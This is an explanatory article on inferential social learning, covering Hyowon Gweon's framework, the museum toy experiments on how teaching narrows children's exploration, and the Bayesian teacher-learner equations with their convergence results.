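# Inferential Social Learning and How Teachers Predict What Learners Will Conclude

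## What the framework claims and the ideas it rests on

Inferential social learning is an account of how people learn from one another and how they teach. Hyowon Gweon, a psychologist at Stanford University, set it out in *Inferential social learning* (2021). She claims that learning from others and helping others learn are the same sort of mental work. In both, people draw probabilistic inferences and rely on an intuitive understanding of how other people think, plan and act. As Gelpi and Buchsbaum point out in *Children as cultural explorers* (2022), societies have built up more knowledge than one generation could develop on its own, so every child has to learn from other people.

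In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011), an adult in a science museum showed preschoolers a toy made of coloured plastic pipes. She said, "I'm going to show you how my toy works," pulled a yellow tube out of a purple one to make the toy squeak, did it again, and left the child to play. She didn't show the toy's other functions: a button inside a blue tube turned on a light, a yellow pad played notes, and a pair of black tubes hid a mirror. The child had reason to think the toy only squeaked, because an adult who knew the toy and had promised to show how it worked stopped after one function. These children tried fewer things with the toy, and found fewer of its other functions, than children who saw the adult make it squeak apparently by accident.

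### Copying, trusting and inferring

Gweon contrasted her account with the view of social learning as a "passive process of copying and trusting others". In the Jacobs Foundation's *Hyowon Gweon*, a profile of her research, she says this view is attractive because imitating or believing someone else looks like an easy substitute for finding out by oneself. In the toy example, a child who only copies learns to make the toy squeak, and one who only trusts comes to believe that the yellow tube squeaks, but neither has any reason to think that the rest of the toy does nothing.

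Children do copy a great deal, including steps that plainly achieve nothing, a habit psychologists call over-imitation. In *Learning from others*, Shafto, Goodman and Frank interpret this as a sensible guess about what a knowledgeable person was doing, rather than as blind copying. For example, someone who knows how a box works might press two buttons at once to turn on its light. That person could have pressed just one button if one were enough, but had to press both if the light needs both. The double press is therefore some evidence that both buttons matter, which gives a child reason to repeat it. Adults in an experiment by Noah Goodman and colleagues reasoned this way. They concluded that both buttons were necessary when the person pressing them knew the toy, but were unsure when the person didn't.

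Infants are also selective about what they copy. György Gergely and colleagues showed infants an adult who lit up a toy with her head, and the infants copied this odd method more often when the adult's hands had been free than when they were busy. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) interpret this to mean that the infants inferred that an adult with free hands must have had a particular reason for using her head.

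None of this refutes the better versions of the copying view. Biologists who study social learning generally think it is selective. They describe strategies such as copying successful or prestigious individuals, which an animal can follow without any idea of what others are thinking. Gweon, Fan and Kim (2023), in *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn*, accept that children tend to imitate and to trust, but they attribute children's selectivity to inferences about who is doing what and why, rather than to learned rules about whom to copy.

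The toy tests that better than over-imitation does, because the adult and the action can stay the same while the reason changes. In one version of the museum study, the adult said the same words and produced the same squeak, then broke off because she had forgotten to write something down. Children who saw this explored more widely than those whose teacher had simply finished. A rule about whom to copy can't explain this difference. Further rules for interruptions and accidents could be added, but a child who considers why the adult stopped doesn't need them. *Learning from other minds* (2021) makes a similar argument against reinforcement learning models of social learning, which explain behaviour by the rewards that past actions brought. It argues that such models need to represent how other people's unseen mental states cause what they do.

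### Two inferences that depend on each other

The learner reasons backwards from what the teacher did to what the teacher must know and intend, and from there to a conclusion about the world. Shafto and colleagues illustrate this with a search for the best coffee in Paris. An obvious tourist buys a cup at one café, probably chosen at random. Véronique, who lives in your neighbourhood, buys one at a second café some way from home. She may know the coffee there is good, or may just have been in a hurry. Madeleine, another neighbour, buys hers at a third, sees you, and nods at the coffee. She knows the area and meant you to notice, so the third café is the best bet, assuming she has good taste.

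Before she touches the toy, the teacher can reason forwards from each demonstration she might give to what the child would conclude from it. If she shows only the squeak, the child will probably conclude that the toy does nothing else. If she shows all four functions, the child will learn all four and have little left to look for. The conclusion she expects the child to draw is the predicted reception of her demonstration. To predict it, she needs a learner model, a picture of what this child already believes, wants, can perceive and will infer. A child who had found the light yesterday would need a different demonstration.

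The child and the adult are each reasoning about the other. The child takes the missing functions as evidence because she assumes the adult chose what to show with the child's conclusions in mind, and the adult can foresee this because she expects the child to make that assumption. Bayesian models of teaching handle this apparent regress by starting from what a learner would conclude if nobody had chosen the evidence for her, then strengthening that conclusion with each round of reasoning.

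The museum child reached a false conclusion because the experimenter had deliberately held back three functions. This kind of inference is only as reliable as the assumption that the teacher is knowledgeable and is willing and free to show everything.

Definitions of "teacher" vary in breadth. For Gweon and colleagues, anyone who produces something observable is a teacher insofar as somebody can learn from it, so a stranger who presses a button for her own amusement counts if a child is watching. Bonawitz and colleagues limited the term to a knowledgeable, helpful partner who is instructing someone less knowledgeable. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* cites a definition by Michael Tomasello and colleagues that requires one animal to intend that another learn, which would exclude the stranger. The broad definition suits the framework's account of learners, since people do learn from strangers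 who press buttons. It suits the account of teachers less well, because the stranger isn't predicting anybody's conclusions, and Gweon's account of choosing evidence applies only to people who care what the learner will end up believing.

### Beliefs, goals, costs and rewards

People explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, goals and other mental states that they can't see. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. The adult pulled the tube because she wanted a squeak and believed that pulling would produce one, and without that belief the same movement would have been an accident.

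Gweon and colleagues use a broader term, commonsense psychology, for theory of mind together with an understanding of the costs and rewards that people expect from their actions. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues call this understanding of costs and rewards the naive utility calculus. They propose that people, from early in life, assume that others choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is its expected reward minus its expected cost. An observer who assumes this can use someone's choices to infer the costs and rewards behind them.

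In one experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The puppet chose each food equally often, but the children said it preferred crackers, so they had taken the distance into account. In another experiment, one puppet liked crackers much more than cookies and a second liked them equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that liked crackers more than cookies, though neither puppet had tried to climb.

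Children can also infer what someone knows from what they choose, as a learner must do when judging a teacher. Two puppets each chose a rambutan over an African cucumber, and one of them then said "yuck". Four-year-olds could tell that this was the puppet who had never encountered these fruits before, because someone who knew the taste would have chosen differently.

The adult's silence about the light is informative because showing one more function takes only a few seconds. If the adult values the child's understanding of the toy at all, those seconds are worth taking, so the adult most likely showed no other function because there isn't one. On a machine with a hundred functions, the same silence would be weak evidence, because demonstrating them all would take too long. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues derived a similar prediction, that observers should be less surprised by an incomplete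 demonstration when a toy has many functions, and noted that it was untested. They also let one person's rewards depend on another's. For example, a teacher may find it rewarding that the learner learns something useful, or something that would have been hard to discover alone.

The naive utility calculus is a theory of what people *assume* about how others behave, not of how people actually behave, and Jara-Ettinger and colleagues state explicitly that the two may differ. Economists have long known that utility theory fails to predict many real choices. The assumption can still be useful, just as people can catch balls even though their intuitions about physics are partly wrong. Liu and Spelke (2016) describe five-year-olds as inferring beliefs and desires from actions by assuming that people plan to maximize utility, but they treat the origins of this assumption in infancy as an open question.

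### Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule specifies how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. The hypotheses here are that the toy only squeaks and that it does other things as well. Each has a prior, which is the degree of belief in it before the evidence comes in, and a likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the results so that they add up to one gives the posteriors, which are the degrees of belief after the evidence.

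An example with made-up numbers shows how a teacher changes this calculation. Suppose the child starts out at fifty-fifty on whether the toy only squeaks or does something more. She thinks a knowledgeable and helpful adult would be certain to demonstrate just the squeak if the toy only squeaks, but would stop at the squeak one time in ten if it did more. After the demonstration, the odds are ten to one that the toy only squeaks, or about 91%. If the adult instead sets off the squeak by accident while lifting the toy onto the table, the child should stay at fifty-fifty, because that accident is equally likely whether or not the toy also has a hidden light. The priors and the squeak are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the likelihood, which is how probable it is that this person would do this thing under each hypothesis. Shafto and colleagues call that term "fundamentally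 psychological" for this reason.

### Where the ideas came from

Gweon's 2021 article mostly synthesized existing work, some of which she had contributed to. The mathematics for inferring goals from behaviour draws heavily on *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009). Planning goes from goals and beliefs to actions, and an observer has to work backwards from the actions to the goals and beliefs, much as vision has to recover objects from a flat image. The approach is still in use, and *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) applies it to how people relate to each other.

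In 2008 Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman modelled the teacher's side of the problem, treating teaching as choosing evidence for its effect on the learner's beliefs. This line of work responds to an old puzzle about how people learn so much from so few examples. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that, under certain conditions, no learner can be sure of identifying a language from examples, yet children learn languages. Shafto and colleagues trace this conflict to who chooses the examples. Gold's proof allows an adversary to choose them. Random examples make the problem easier, and examples from a helpful person who knows the answer should make it easier still.

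The museum study tested that model with preschoolers. Shafto, Goodman, Gweon and Laura Schulz were among its authors. Schulz also supervised Gweon's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Learning in the social context* (2012). In a separate experiment, Gweon and colleagues let 15-month-olds watch someone take three blue toys from a box of blue and yellow ones. All three had the same hidden property, such as squeaking. The infants seemed to expect every toy in the box to share the property when most were blue, but not when blue toys were rare, as if they had worked out that the person must have been picking blue ones on purpose.

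### What kind of theory it is

Young children don't consciously multiply priors by likelihoods to understand what someone is doing. Baker and colleagues compare understanding an action to seeing, which happens "unconsciously and effortlessly" although the computation behind it is hard. In *The cognitive scientist studying how children think about others' minds*, Julian Jara-Ettinger likewise told Brookman-Byrne that people often don't notice they are thinking about other minds. Baker and colleagues call their models ideal observers. Such a model computes the best conclusion the evidence allows under stated assumptions, and researchers then check how close people come to it. It can accurately predict what people conclude, and how confidently, without establishing how the brain reaches that conclusion. Baker and colleagues note that their models are compatible with two possibilities: an observer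 might consult a theory of how people plan, or she might use her own planning processes to simulate the other person's.

Agreement with an ideal model is also weaker evidence when a simple rule would give the same answers. Baker and colleagues tested for this in experiments where people watched animated figures move through simple mazes. In one experiment, people judged, looking back, which goal a figure had been heading for partway along its path. The best inverse-planning model correlated with their judgments at 0.95, but a rule that used only the direction the figure was heading correlated at 0.91. In another experiment, people saw a figure reach its goal from several starting points, sometimes by the same detour, and predicted its route from a new one. Inverse planning correlated with their predictions at 0.96, while the simple rule correlated at 0.54, even after the researchers had extended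 it to handle the task. The same problem arises with teaching. If the toys are small, an adult who habitually shows every function of every toy will behave just like one who has thought hard about what the child will conclude.

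## How a teacher's choice and a learner's inference are computed

In the made-up example with Bayes's rule, the child assumed that a helpful adult would stop at the squeak one time in ten if the toy did more. Bayes's rule takes that figure as an input. The figure depends on what a helpful adult would show, which depends on what she expects the child to conclude, which in turn depends on the figure. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) expressed this circular dependence as two equations and solved them together. Their paper gives the full version of the model Shafto and Goodman first presented in 2008.

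### Weak, strong and pedagogical sampling

What a learner should conclude from an example depends on how someone chose it. Suppose a room holds ten objects. Five are animals, and two of those are cats. Someone has a concept in mind, perhaps "cat" or "animal", and a learner has to work out which.

In weak sampling, the person picks any object in the room at random and then says truthfully whether it belongs to the concept. If she is thinking of "cat" and lands on a desk, she says that the desk isn't one. That rules out "furniture" but leaves a vast number of other concepts open. The probability of picking any particular object is the same whatever the concept is:

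$$P(d\mid h)=\frac{1}{n}$$

Here *h* is a hypothesis, *d* is the data (the example the learner sees) and *n* is the number of objects. *P*(*d*|*h*) is the probability of *d* if *h* is true. If the person picks a cat at random and says that it belongs, the learner has no more reason to infer "cat" than "animal", because the probability of that example is one in ten under both hypotheses.

In strong sampling, the person picks at random from the objects that do belong to the concept:

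$$P(d\mid h)=\frac{1}{|h|}$$

where |*h*| is the number of objects that the concept covers. A particular cat now turns up with probability 1/2 if the concept is "cat" and 1/5 if it is "animal", so one cat favours "cat" by 2.5 to one. Three independent picks that all land on cats favour it by about 16 to one. People seem to reason this way about words. Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum found that children and adults extended a new word more broadly after one example than after three.

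A teacher chooses examples based on what the learner will conclude from them, rather than picking at random in either way. Someone teaching "animal" with two examples would choose a cat and a goldfish rather than the two cats, because two cats would make the learner think of cats. The probability of an example in pedagogical sampling therefore depends on which other concepts the learner might confuse with the right one, so it has no formula as short as the other two.

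### The teacher's equation and the learner's

The teacher's equation is:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\propto \big(P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)\big)^{\alpha}$$

The left side is the probability that a teacher who knows *h* to be true will show *d*. On the right, *P*<sub>learner</sub>(*h*|*d*) is the teacher's prediction of how strongly the learner would believe *h* after seeing *d*. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To find the probabilities, one calculates the right side for every example the teacher could truthfully show, then divides each result by the sum of all the results so that the probabilities add up to one.

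The exponent α (alpha) sets how strongly the teacher favours the better examples. Suppose one demonstration would leave the learner 80% sure of the truth and another only 20% sure. With α at 0, the teacher shows both equally often, because any positive number to the power of zero is one. She then chooses at random among the true examples, as in strong sampling. With α at 1, she shows the better one four times as often, and with α at 2, sixteen times as often. As α grows further, she gets closer to always choosing the best example.

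Shafto and colleagues kept α at 1 for all their results, so a teacher who knows which example is best still sometimes picks a worse one. They did this because the best example is only reliably best if the teacher knows exactly what the learner believes and how the learner reasons. A teacher who might be wrong about that does better to spread her choices over several good examples. Shafto and colleagues also suggest that a learner could estimate α for a particular person from the examples that person gives, and so find out how helpful that person is.

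The learner's equation is Bayes's rule, with the teacher's choice as the likelihood:

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)\propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\,P(h)$$

where *P*(*h*) is the learner's prior.

Each equation depends on the other's solution. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who chooses at random, work out what a learner would conclude from that teacher, then work out what a helpful teacher would show that learner, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. At this stage, called a fixed point, the teacher chooses based on how the learner will actually interpret her, and the learner is right about how she chooses.

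Shafto and colleagues' model, like the ideal observers of Baker and colleagues, describes the result of the reasoning rather than the steps people take to reach it. It is hard to see how people could go through all the rounds. In one game in the paper, a teacher conveys a rectangle on a board by marking two points as inside or outside it. Even on a coarse grid of 36 squares, the calculation covers 196 rectangles and 5,040 pairs of labelled points.

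### A toy with one function or two

A toy has either one function or two, and the learner thinks these equally likely. The teacher knows which it is. She can show one function or both, but can show both only if there are two. Let α be 1. A teacher who gave no thought to the learner would pick at random from the demonstrations open to her, with these probabilities:

| | Toy has one function | Toy has two functions |
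|---|---|---|
| Teacher shows one | 1 | 1/2 |
| Teacher shows both | 0 | 1/2 |

A learner who expects this random teacher may see only one function. The probability of that demonstration is 1 if the toy has one function and 1/2 if it has two. The priors are equal and cancel out, so the learner's belief that there is only one function is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2), or 2/3. This is higher than the prior of 1/2 because a random teacher with a two-function toy would have shown both functions half the time. A learner who sees both functions is certain that there are two.

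A helpful teacher who is thinking about this learner has no choice to make if the toy has one function. If it has two, the learner would assign a probability of only 1/3 to there being two after seeing one, but would be certain after seeing both. With α at 1, the teacher chooses in proportion to these probabilities, 1/3 and 1, so she shows one function a quarter of the time and both three quarters of the time.

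A learner who expects this helpful teacher should treat a demonstration of a single function as stronger evidence that the toy has only one. The teacher would still show a single function with probability 1 if the toy had one, but with probability only 1/4 if it had two. The learner's probability that the toy has only one function becomes 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4), or 4/5.

The teacher can foresee that inference too. If the toy has two functions, showing one would now leave the learner with a belief of only 1/5 in the truth, while showing both would make the learner certain. She chooses between them in proportion to those beliefs, 1/5 to 1, so she shows one function a sixth of the time. A learner who expects this and sees one function believes with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 1/6), or 6/7, that the toy has only one.

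The learner at 2/3 doesn't reason about a helpful teacher. The learner at 4/5 reasons about a teacher who is thinking about the learner at 2/3, and the learner at 6/7 reasons about a teacher who is thinking about the learner at 4/5. Further rounds give 8/9, then 10/11, and the belief approaches 1. The more confidently a learner infers from seeing one function that there are no others, the more misleading it is to show just one of two. A helpful teacher therefore does so less often, which lets the learner make the inference with even more confidence. The belief rises slowly, reaching 96% after ten rounds of teacher and learner and passing 99% after 49.

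The learner's step rescales each row of the table so that it adds up to one, and the teacher's step does the same for each column. When the priors are equal and α is 1, the procedure consists of only these two steps.

Other values of α change both how quickly the learner's belief converges and the value it converges to. The table shows how strongly the learner believes, after seeing one function, that there is only one.

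| α | Random teacher | After one round | After two rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 1/2 | 66.7% | 73.2% | 74.6% | 75% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 80.0% | 85.7% | 100% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 90.9% | 99.2% | 100% |

A longer chain of reasoning cannot always replace a more careful teacher. One round with α at 2 achieves what takes four rounds with α at 1. But in the row for α at 1/2, the teacher still shows only one of two functions in a third of cases, however long the teacher and learner reason about each other, so the learner is right to stay unsure.

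Shafto and colleagues work through a slightly larger case called the line game. In effect, a line has three positions, a concept is any unbroken run of them, and the teacher marks two positions as inside or outside the concept. To teach the concept that covers the whole line, she could mark the first two positions, the last two or the two ends as inside. Marking either neighbouring pair would leave the learner split between two concepts, while marking the ends would leave only the whole line. One round of the calculation raises the probability that she marks the ends from 1/3 to 1/2. By the same logic, the model predicts that people will teach a rectangle by marking opposite corners, one of several predictions the researchers tested on students.

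The museum toy needs a bigger table, because a child could try any number of things with it. Bonawitz and colleagues compared a helpful teacher with someone who tries some of the possible actions at random, not knowing which of them work. When the actions are random, the child learns nothing about the ones nobody tried, as with the accidental squeak. A teacher should show every function, because leaving one out leaves more hypotheses possible and so lowers the child's belief in the right one. She should also show parts that work rather than parts that don't, because most parts of a toy do nothing and the child therefore learns more from a working one. In an earlier version of the study, Bonawitz and colleagues made the model more realistic by giving the child a prior that favoured small numbers of functions, up to a limit of four, and by letting each action fail 17% of the time, as it did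 when children tried it.

### What the model takes for granted

The teacher and the learner must consider the same hypotheses. If the learner suspects the toy has a third function, a teacher who considers only one or two will predict the wrong conclusion. The teacher also has to know the learner's priors, which can matter more than they appear to in the worked example. Suppose the learner starts out three to one in favour of two functions, with α still at 1. When the teacher shows one function, the learner's belief that there is only one rises from 25% to 40%, then 47%, then 49%, as the calculation is repeated, and settles at 50%. Because this learner favours two functions so strongly, showing just one is less misleading, and a teacher who chooses in proportion still does so a third of the time when the toy has two. With α at 2, the same learner would end up certain that there is only one.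 The learner in the worked example therefore approaches certainty partly because the priors are even.

The teacher must know the truth and want the learner to know it. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), which concerns machines that learn from human teachers, still cites the 2014 model as the formal account of teaching and singles out its assumption of helpful intent. A little doubt about the teacher's intent weakens the learner's inference only slightly. If a learner thinks there is a 10% chance that the teacher is picking at random, and otherwise expects her always to show both functions when there are two, the learner should be about 95% sure after seeing one function that there is only one. But a teacher who knows of only one function would show one whether or not there was a second, so the learner should stay at 50%.

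Finally, the 2014 equations do not account for the effort of demonstrating. If the effort of showing both functions halved the teacher's tendency to do so, the learner's belief would level off at 75%, because laziness could then explain a short demonstration.

### The same recursion in language

A listener can draw conclusions from the words a speaker didn't use, much as a child can from the functions a teacher didn't show. In 2012 Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published a model of this inference, now called the rational speech act model. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes three layers in its basic version: a literal listener who takes words at face value, a speaker who chooses words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener who interprets the words with that speaker in mind.

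Frank and Goodman's example has a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker may use one word to pick out one of them. A literal listener who hears "blue" considers the two blue objects equally likely. With α at 1, a speaker who means the blue square is equally likely to say "blue" or "square", since either word gives the literal listener a one-in-two chance of being right. A speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two thirds of the time, because that word fits only one object, and "blue" one third of the time. The pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore weighs 1/2 against 1/3 and is 60% confident that the speaker means the blue square.

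The likeness to the teaching model is exact in one respect. As Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, write the model, the speaker chooses an utterance *u* for a meaning *m* by the rule

$$S(u\mid m)\propto e^{\alpha\left(\log L(m\mid u)-C(u)\right)}$$

where *L*(*m*|*u*) is the listener's belief in that meaning and *C*(*u*) is the cost of saying *u*. If the cost is zero, the right-hand side is just the listener's belief raised to the power α, which is the teacher's equation with different letters. The listener then applies Bayes's rule, as the learner does.

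Researchers who study language usually run their model for only one or two rounds, while Shafto and colleagues run theirs until the numbers stop changing. Shafto and colleagues also point out that a teacher's examples mean something in themselves, whereas people have to learn or negotiate what a word means. They see teaching as being about general truths, such as what a kind of thing does, while models of language use mostly deal with particulars, such as which object someone is talking about.

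### Whether the numbers settle, and where

The 2014 paper solved its equations by iteration, without a general proof that the iteration always converges. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, noticed that with equal priors and α at 1, the rescaling of rows and columns is an algorithm that Richard Sinkhorn and Paul Knopp had analysed in 1967. Sinkhorn and Knopp's theorem guarantees convergence for a large class of square tables, which have as many demonstrations as hypotheses. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, extended the proof to tables of any shape, provided that every demonstration fits some hypothesis and every hypothesis has some demonstration.

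Yang and colleagues also asked when a teacher and learner understand each other perfectly. They scored each pair by the average probability the learner assigns to the truth. For the toy with one function or two, a teacher who chooses at random and a learner who knows this score 2/3. The score rises to 4/5 after one round and converges to 1 with more rounds. They proved that a square table leads to a perfect score only if its rows and columns can be reordered so that every entry on one side of the diagonal is zero and every entry on the diagonal is nonzero.

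A toy with up to three functions shows why that shape helps. The inferences depend on the demonstration of three functions, which is possible only on a toy that has three, so a teacher with that toy shows all three. Showing two then comes to mean that the toy has exactly two, since a teacher with a three-function toy would have shown three, and showing one likewise comes to mean that it has exactly one. Yang and colleagues' small example has the same pattern of possible and impossible demonstrations as the toy with one function or two, but it starts from a table that marks only which demonstrations are possible. The learner's belief in that example still approaches 1, going 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and so on.

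When no demonstration is impossible, the solution can depend entirely on the starting point. Suppose the teacher may only hold up a red card or a blue card, and neither has anything to do with the toy. If she chooses at random, the learner learns nothing from the cards, which gives her no reason to prefer either one, so random choice is a fixed point. A perfect code, in which red means the toy has one function and blue means it has two, is also a fixed point. Shafto and colleagues recognized that their equations generally have several solutions, so they had to specify how the teacher chooses before the reasoning starts. They usually assume that she samples at random from true examples, which seems natural for squeaks and rectangles but less so for coloured cards.

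α matters here as well. Imagine that the cards begin with a slight lean, so that the teacher holds up red for 60% of one-function toys and 40% of two-function toys. With α at 1, the lean stays at 60% for ever. With α at 2, it grows to 69% after one round and goes on growing towards a perfect code, but with α at 1/2 it shrinks to 55% and eventually disappears. Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that this turning point at 1 holds much more widely, for tables with as many words as meanings, equally likely meanings, no costs and no impossible pairings. Below 1, the best outcome by the recursion's own measure is for words to carry no information, and above 1 it is for them to carry as much as possible.

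That measure is a weighted sum of how well the listener does, multiplied by α, and how random the speaker's choices are. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret randomness as saved effort, because a speaker who chooses words precisely has to work harder. They showed that the sum never falls with further reasoning, and since it has an upper limit, it must settle. Researchers had supposed that each round of reasoning also improves communication, but the listener can do worse along the way. In one of their simulations, with α at 0.9, the pair understood each other less well after further reasoning than when they started.

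The proofs also bear on the assumption that teacher and learner see the problem the same way. In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) treated teaching as a problem of optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that began with how to move a pile of earth into a new shape with the least work. Their theory covers unequal priors, like those of the learner who started at three to one, and they proved that small differences between the two people's tables lead to small differences in what they do. In simulations, they changed 3% of the entries in one person's table of 100 demonstrations and 100 hypotheses. Pairs who had reasoned until the numbers settled kept more of their understanding than pairs who had stopped after one round. A greedier teacher, meaning one with a higher value of a parameter much like α, was more fragile. If the two disagree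 even slightly about which example goes best with which hypothesis, a very greedy pair can end up completely mismatched. This supports the reason Shafto and colleagues gave for a teacher who doesn't always choose the single best example.

Two later papers relax the assumption that the teacher and learner solve a single table once. In *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020), the teacher gives examples one at a time, and both people solve a new table after each example, based on the learner's updated beliefs. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) treats the number of rounds as a budget that varies between people and estimates it from their behaviour.

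People may go through only a few rounds of reasoning. Zaslavsky and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Adam Vogel and colleagues in which people heard a one-word description and guessed which of three faces the speaker meant. The model's match with their guesses improved over the first few rounds and then got worse. The standard version fitted best after one round, with a correlation of 0.98. But a variant with a different α fitted almost as well after five rounds, at 0.97, so we can't tell from these data how many rounds people went through.

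## What learners conclude from what a teacher leaves out

A learner needs only one round of this reasoning to treat a missing demonstration as evidence. If the squeaking toy also had a light, the adult in the museum would have known about it, would have wanted the child to know too, and could have shown it. Because she didn't, the child can infer that the toy probably has no light.

The conclusion is justified only if the teacher knows the toy, wants to help, and was free to continue. An adult who has never seen the toy would stop at the squeak whether or not there was a light. An adult who knows the toy but is squeaking it for her own amusement might do the same. An adult who has to leave halfway through may have been about to show the light.

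When a teacher is ignorant, interrupted or not really teaching, the child should keep her earlier beliefs about the rest of the toy. The account therefore predicts that she will explore about as widely as a child who saw no demonstration, and that only a proper lesson will make her explore less. If accidents and sudden departures simply made a toy more exciting, children who saw them should explore *more* than children who saw no demonstration.

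### The museum experiment

Bonawitz and colleagues tested this by giving the pipe toy, with its four functions, to 85 children aged four to six. Twenty-five got the lesson about the squeak, and twenty got the interrupted version. For another twenty, the adult said she had just found the toy, pulled the tube as if by accident, and did it again in apparent surprise. For the last twenty, the adult only admired the toy for a couple of seconds and put it back on the table without making it squeak.

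The adult then invited every child, including those who had been taught, to "see if you can figure out how this toy works" and left. Play ended when the child said she was done, or after she had twice stopped for more than five seconds. The researchers counted different kinds of action, so seven pulls on the tube counted as one.

| Average per child | Taught | Interrupted | Accident | No demonstration |
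|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds of play | 119 | 180 | 133 | 206 |
| Kinds of action | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Kinds of action in the first minute | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Share of play spent on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | – |
| Other functions found, out of three | 0.72 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.15 |

The taught children differed significantly from the average of the comparison groups on every measure. They tried fewer things even in the first minute, so stopping sooner doesn't fully explain that difference.

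The account also predicts that the other groups would behave alike, but that statistical test doesn't establish that they did. Those groups found similar numbers of functions, but the children who saw the accident played for only 133 seconds, much closer to the taught children's time than to that of the children who saw no demonstration. The accident also removed two premises at once, because the adult neither knew the toy nor set out to teach anyone about it.

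### When the lesson is for somebody else

A teacher chooses what to show based on who she is teaching. An observer can draw the same conclusion as the learner only if the two know and care about similar things, because otherwise the teacher might have shown the observer something else. A child who watches another child's lesson should therefore explore less afterwards than a child who watches an adult's lesson. In the adult's lesson, the teacher may have left something out because she assumed an adult would already know about it or find it dull.

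In a second experiment, with 64 more children of the same ages, Bonawitz and colleagues taught some children directly. Others watched from about two metres away while the experimenter gave the same lesson to another child or their own parent. A final group heard the experimenter say to herself that she liked making her toy squeak, and saw her do it twice. She owned the toy and was free to continue, but she wasn't teaching, so this group tested the premise about wanting to help.

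| Average per child | Taught directly | Watched a child's lesson | Watched a parent's lesson | Watched the adult amuse herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of action | 3.1 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Share of play spent on the squeaker | 52% | 60% | 37% | 36% |
| Other functions found, out of three | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.31 | 1.00 |

Children who had watched another child being taught played much like those who were taught directly, while those who had watched their parent being taught played much like those who saw no teaching. Total playing time didn't differ reliably this time, so it seems a poor measure of what children conclude about a toy.

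Bonawitz and colleagues couldn't rule out that the children just paid less attention to a familiar parent than to an unfamiliar child, but they pointed out that children learned how to make the squeak equally well in both cases. The researchers also didn't know which difference between adults and children mattered. For example, a preschooler might think that adults know either more or less about toys than she does.

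György Gergely and Gergely Csibra's rival theory, natural pedagogy, says that signals such as eye contact and using a child's name lead the child to treat what follows as worth learning. Children in the interrupted group received plenty of these signals and still explored widely. Those who overheard another child's lesson received none during it and explored narrowly. The signals therefore seem neither necessary nor sufficient for the inference. They may still help, since the experimenter did direct them at the other child. The theory also mostly concerns infants, who may rely on the signals more than preschoolers do.

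### Toddlers in the United States and Yucatán

American preschoolers have spent years with adults who show them things and praise them for repeating what they saw. The praise could have taught them to stick with whatever an adult demonstrates, without reasoning about what the adult left out. Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, looked for the same tendency in children with much less experience of being taught.

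The research began with 77 American two-year-olds and a felt pyramid that could beep and buzz and that hid a mirror and an embroidered duck. As in the first museum experiment, toddlers saw a complete lesson, an interrupted lesson, an accident, or no demonstration. Those who saw the complete lesson spent 66% of their play on the beeper, compared with 48% after an interrupted lesson and 47% after an accident. They also tried fewer kinds of action than any other group. Toddlers who saw an accident or an interruption didn't explore more than those who saw no demonstration, which counts against the idea that surprise explains the difference.

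The second experiment compared 30 children from a large American city with 36 from five Yucatec Mayan villages in southeastern Mexico, all aged two to three and a half. Parents in these villages expect young children to learn mainly by watching adults at work, and seldom give them explicit lessons. The experimenter either taught the child about the beeper or pressed it absent-mindedly while talking on the phone. American children tried 2.9 kinds of action after the lesson and 5.5 after the phone call. Mayan children tried 4.2 and 5.4. Children in both places also spent a larger share of their play on the beeper after the lesson.

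Shneidman and colleagues concluded that children don't need formal schooling to become sensitive to teaching. That seems right, because only four of the 66 children had been to preschool, each for less than a year. It's less clear that the effect is equally strong in both cultures. The lesson narrowed the Mayan children's range of actions less than half as much as the American children's. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference. The study also had no group without a demonstration, so the phone call might have encouraged exploration rather than the lesson discouraging it.

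After the lesson, the older half of the Mayan children spent 85% of their play on the beeper and the younger half 49%, while age made no difference among the taught Americans. Mayan adults speak directly to children more as the children get older, so being spoken to may help the inference develop. The pattern comes from 17 taught Mayan children, but a study of younger children is consistent with it. Shneidman, Gaskins and Woodward (2016), in *Child-directed teaching and social learning at 18 months of age*, found that American infants imitated more overall if an adult had taught them directly on their first visit, but direct teaching made no difference to how much Yucatec Mayan infants imitated.

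Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues also suggested that culture could affect which lessons a child considers relevant. American preschoolers rarely take part in adult activities, which may be why they ignored their parents' lesson. Mayan children do take part, so they might draw conclusions from an adult's lesson as readily as from another child's.

### What the silence means to a child

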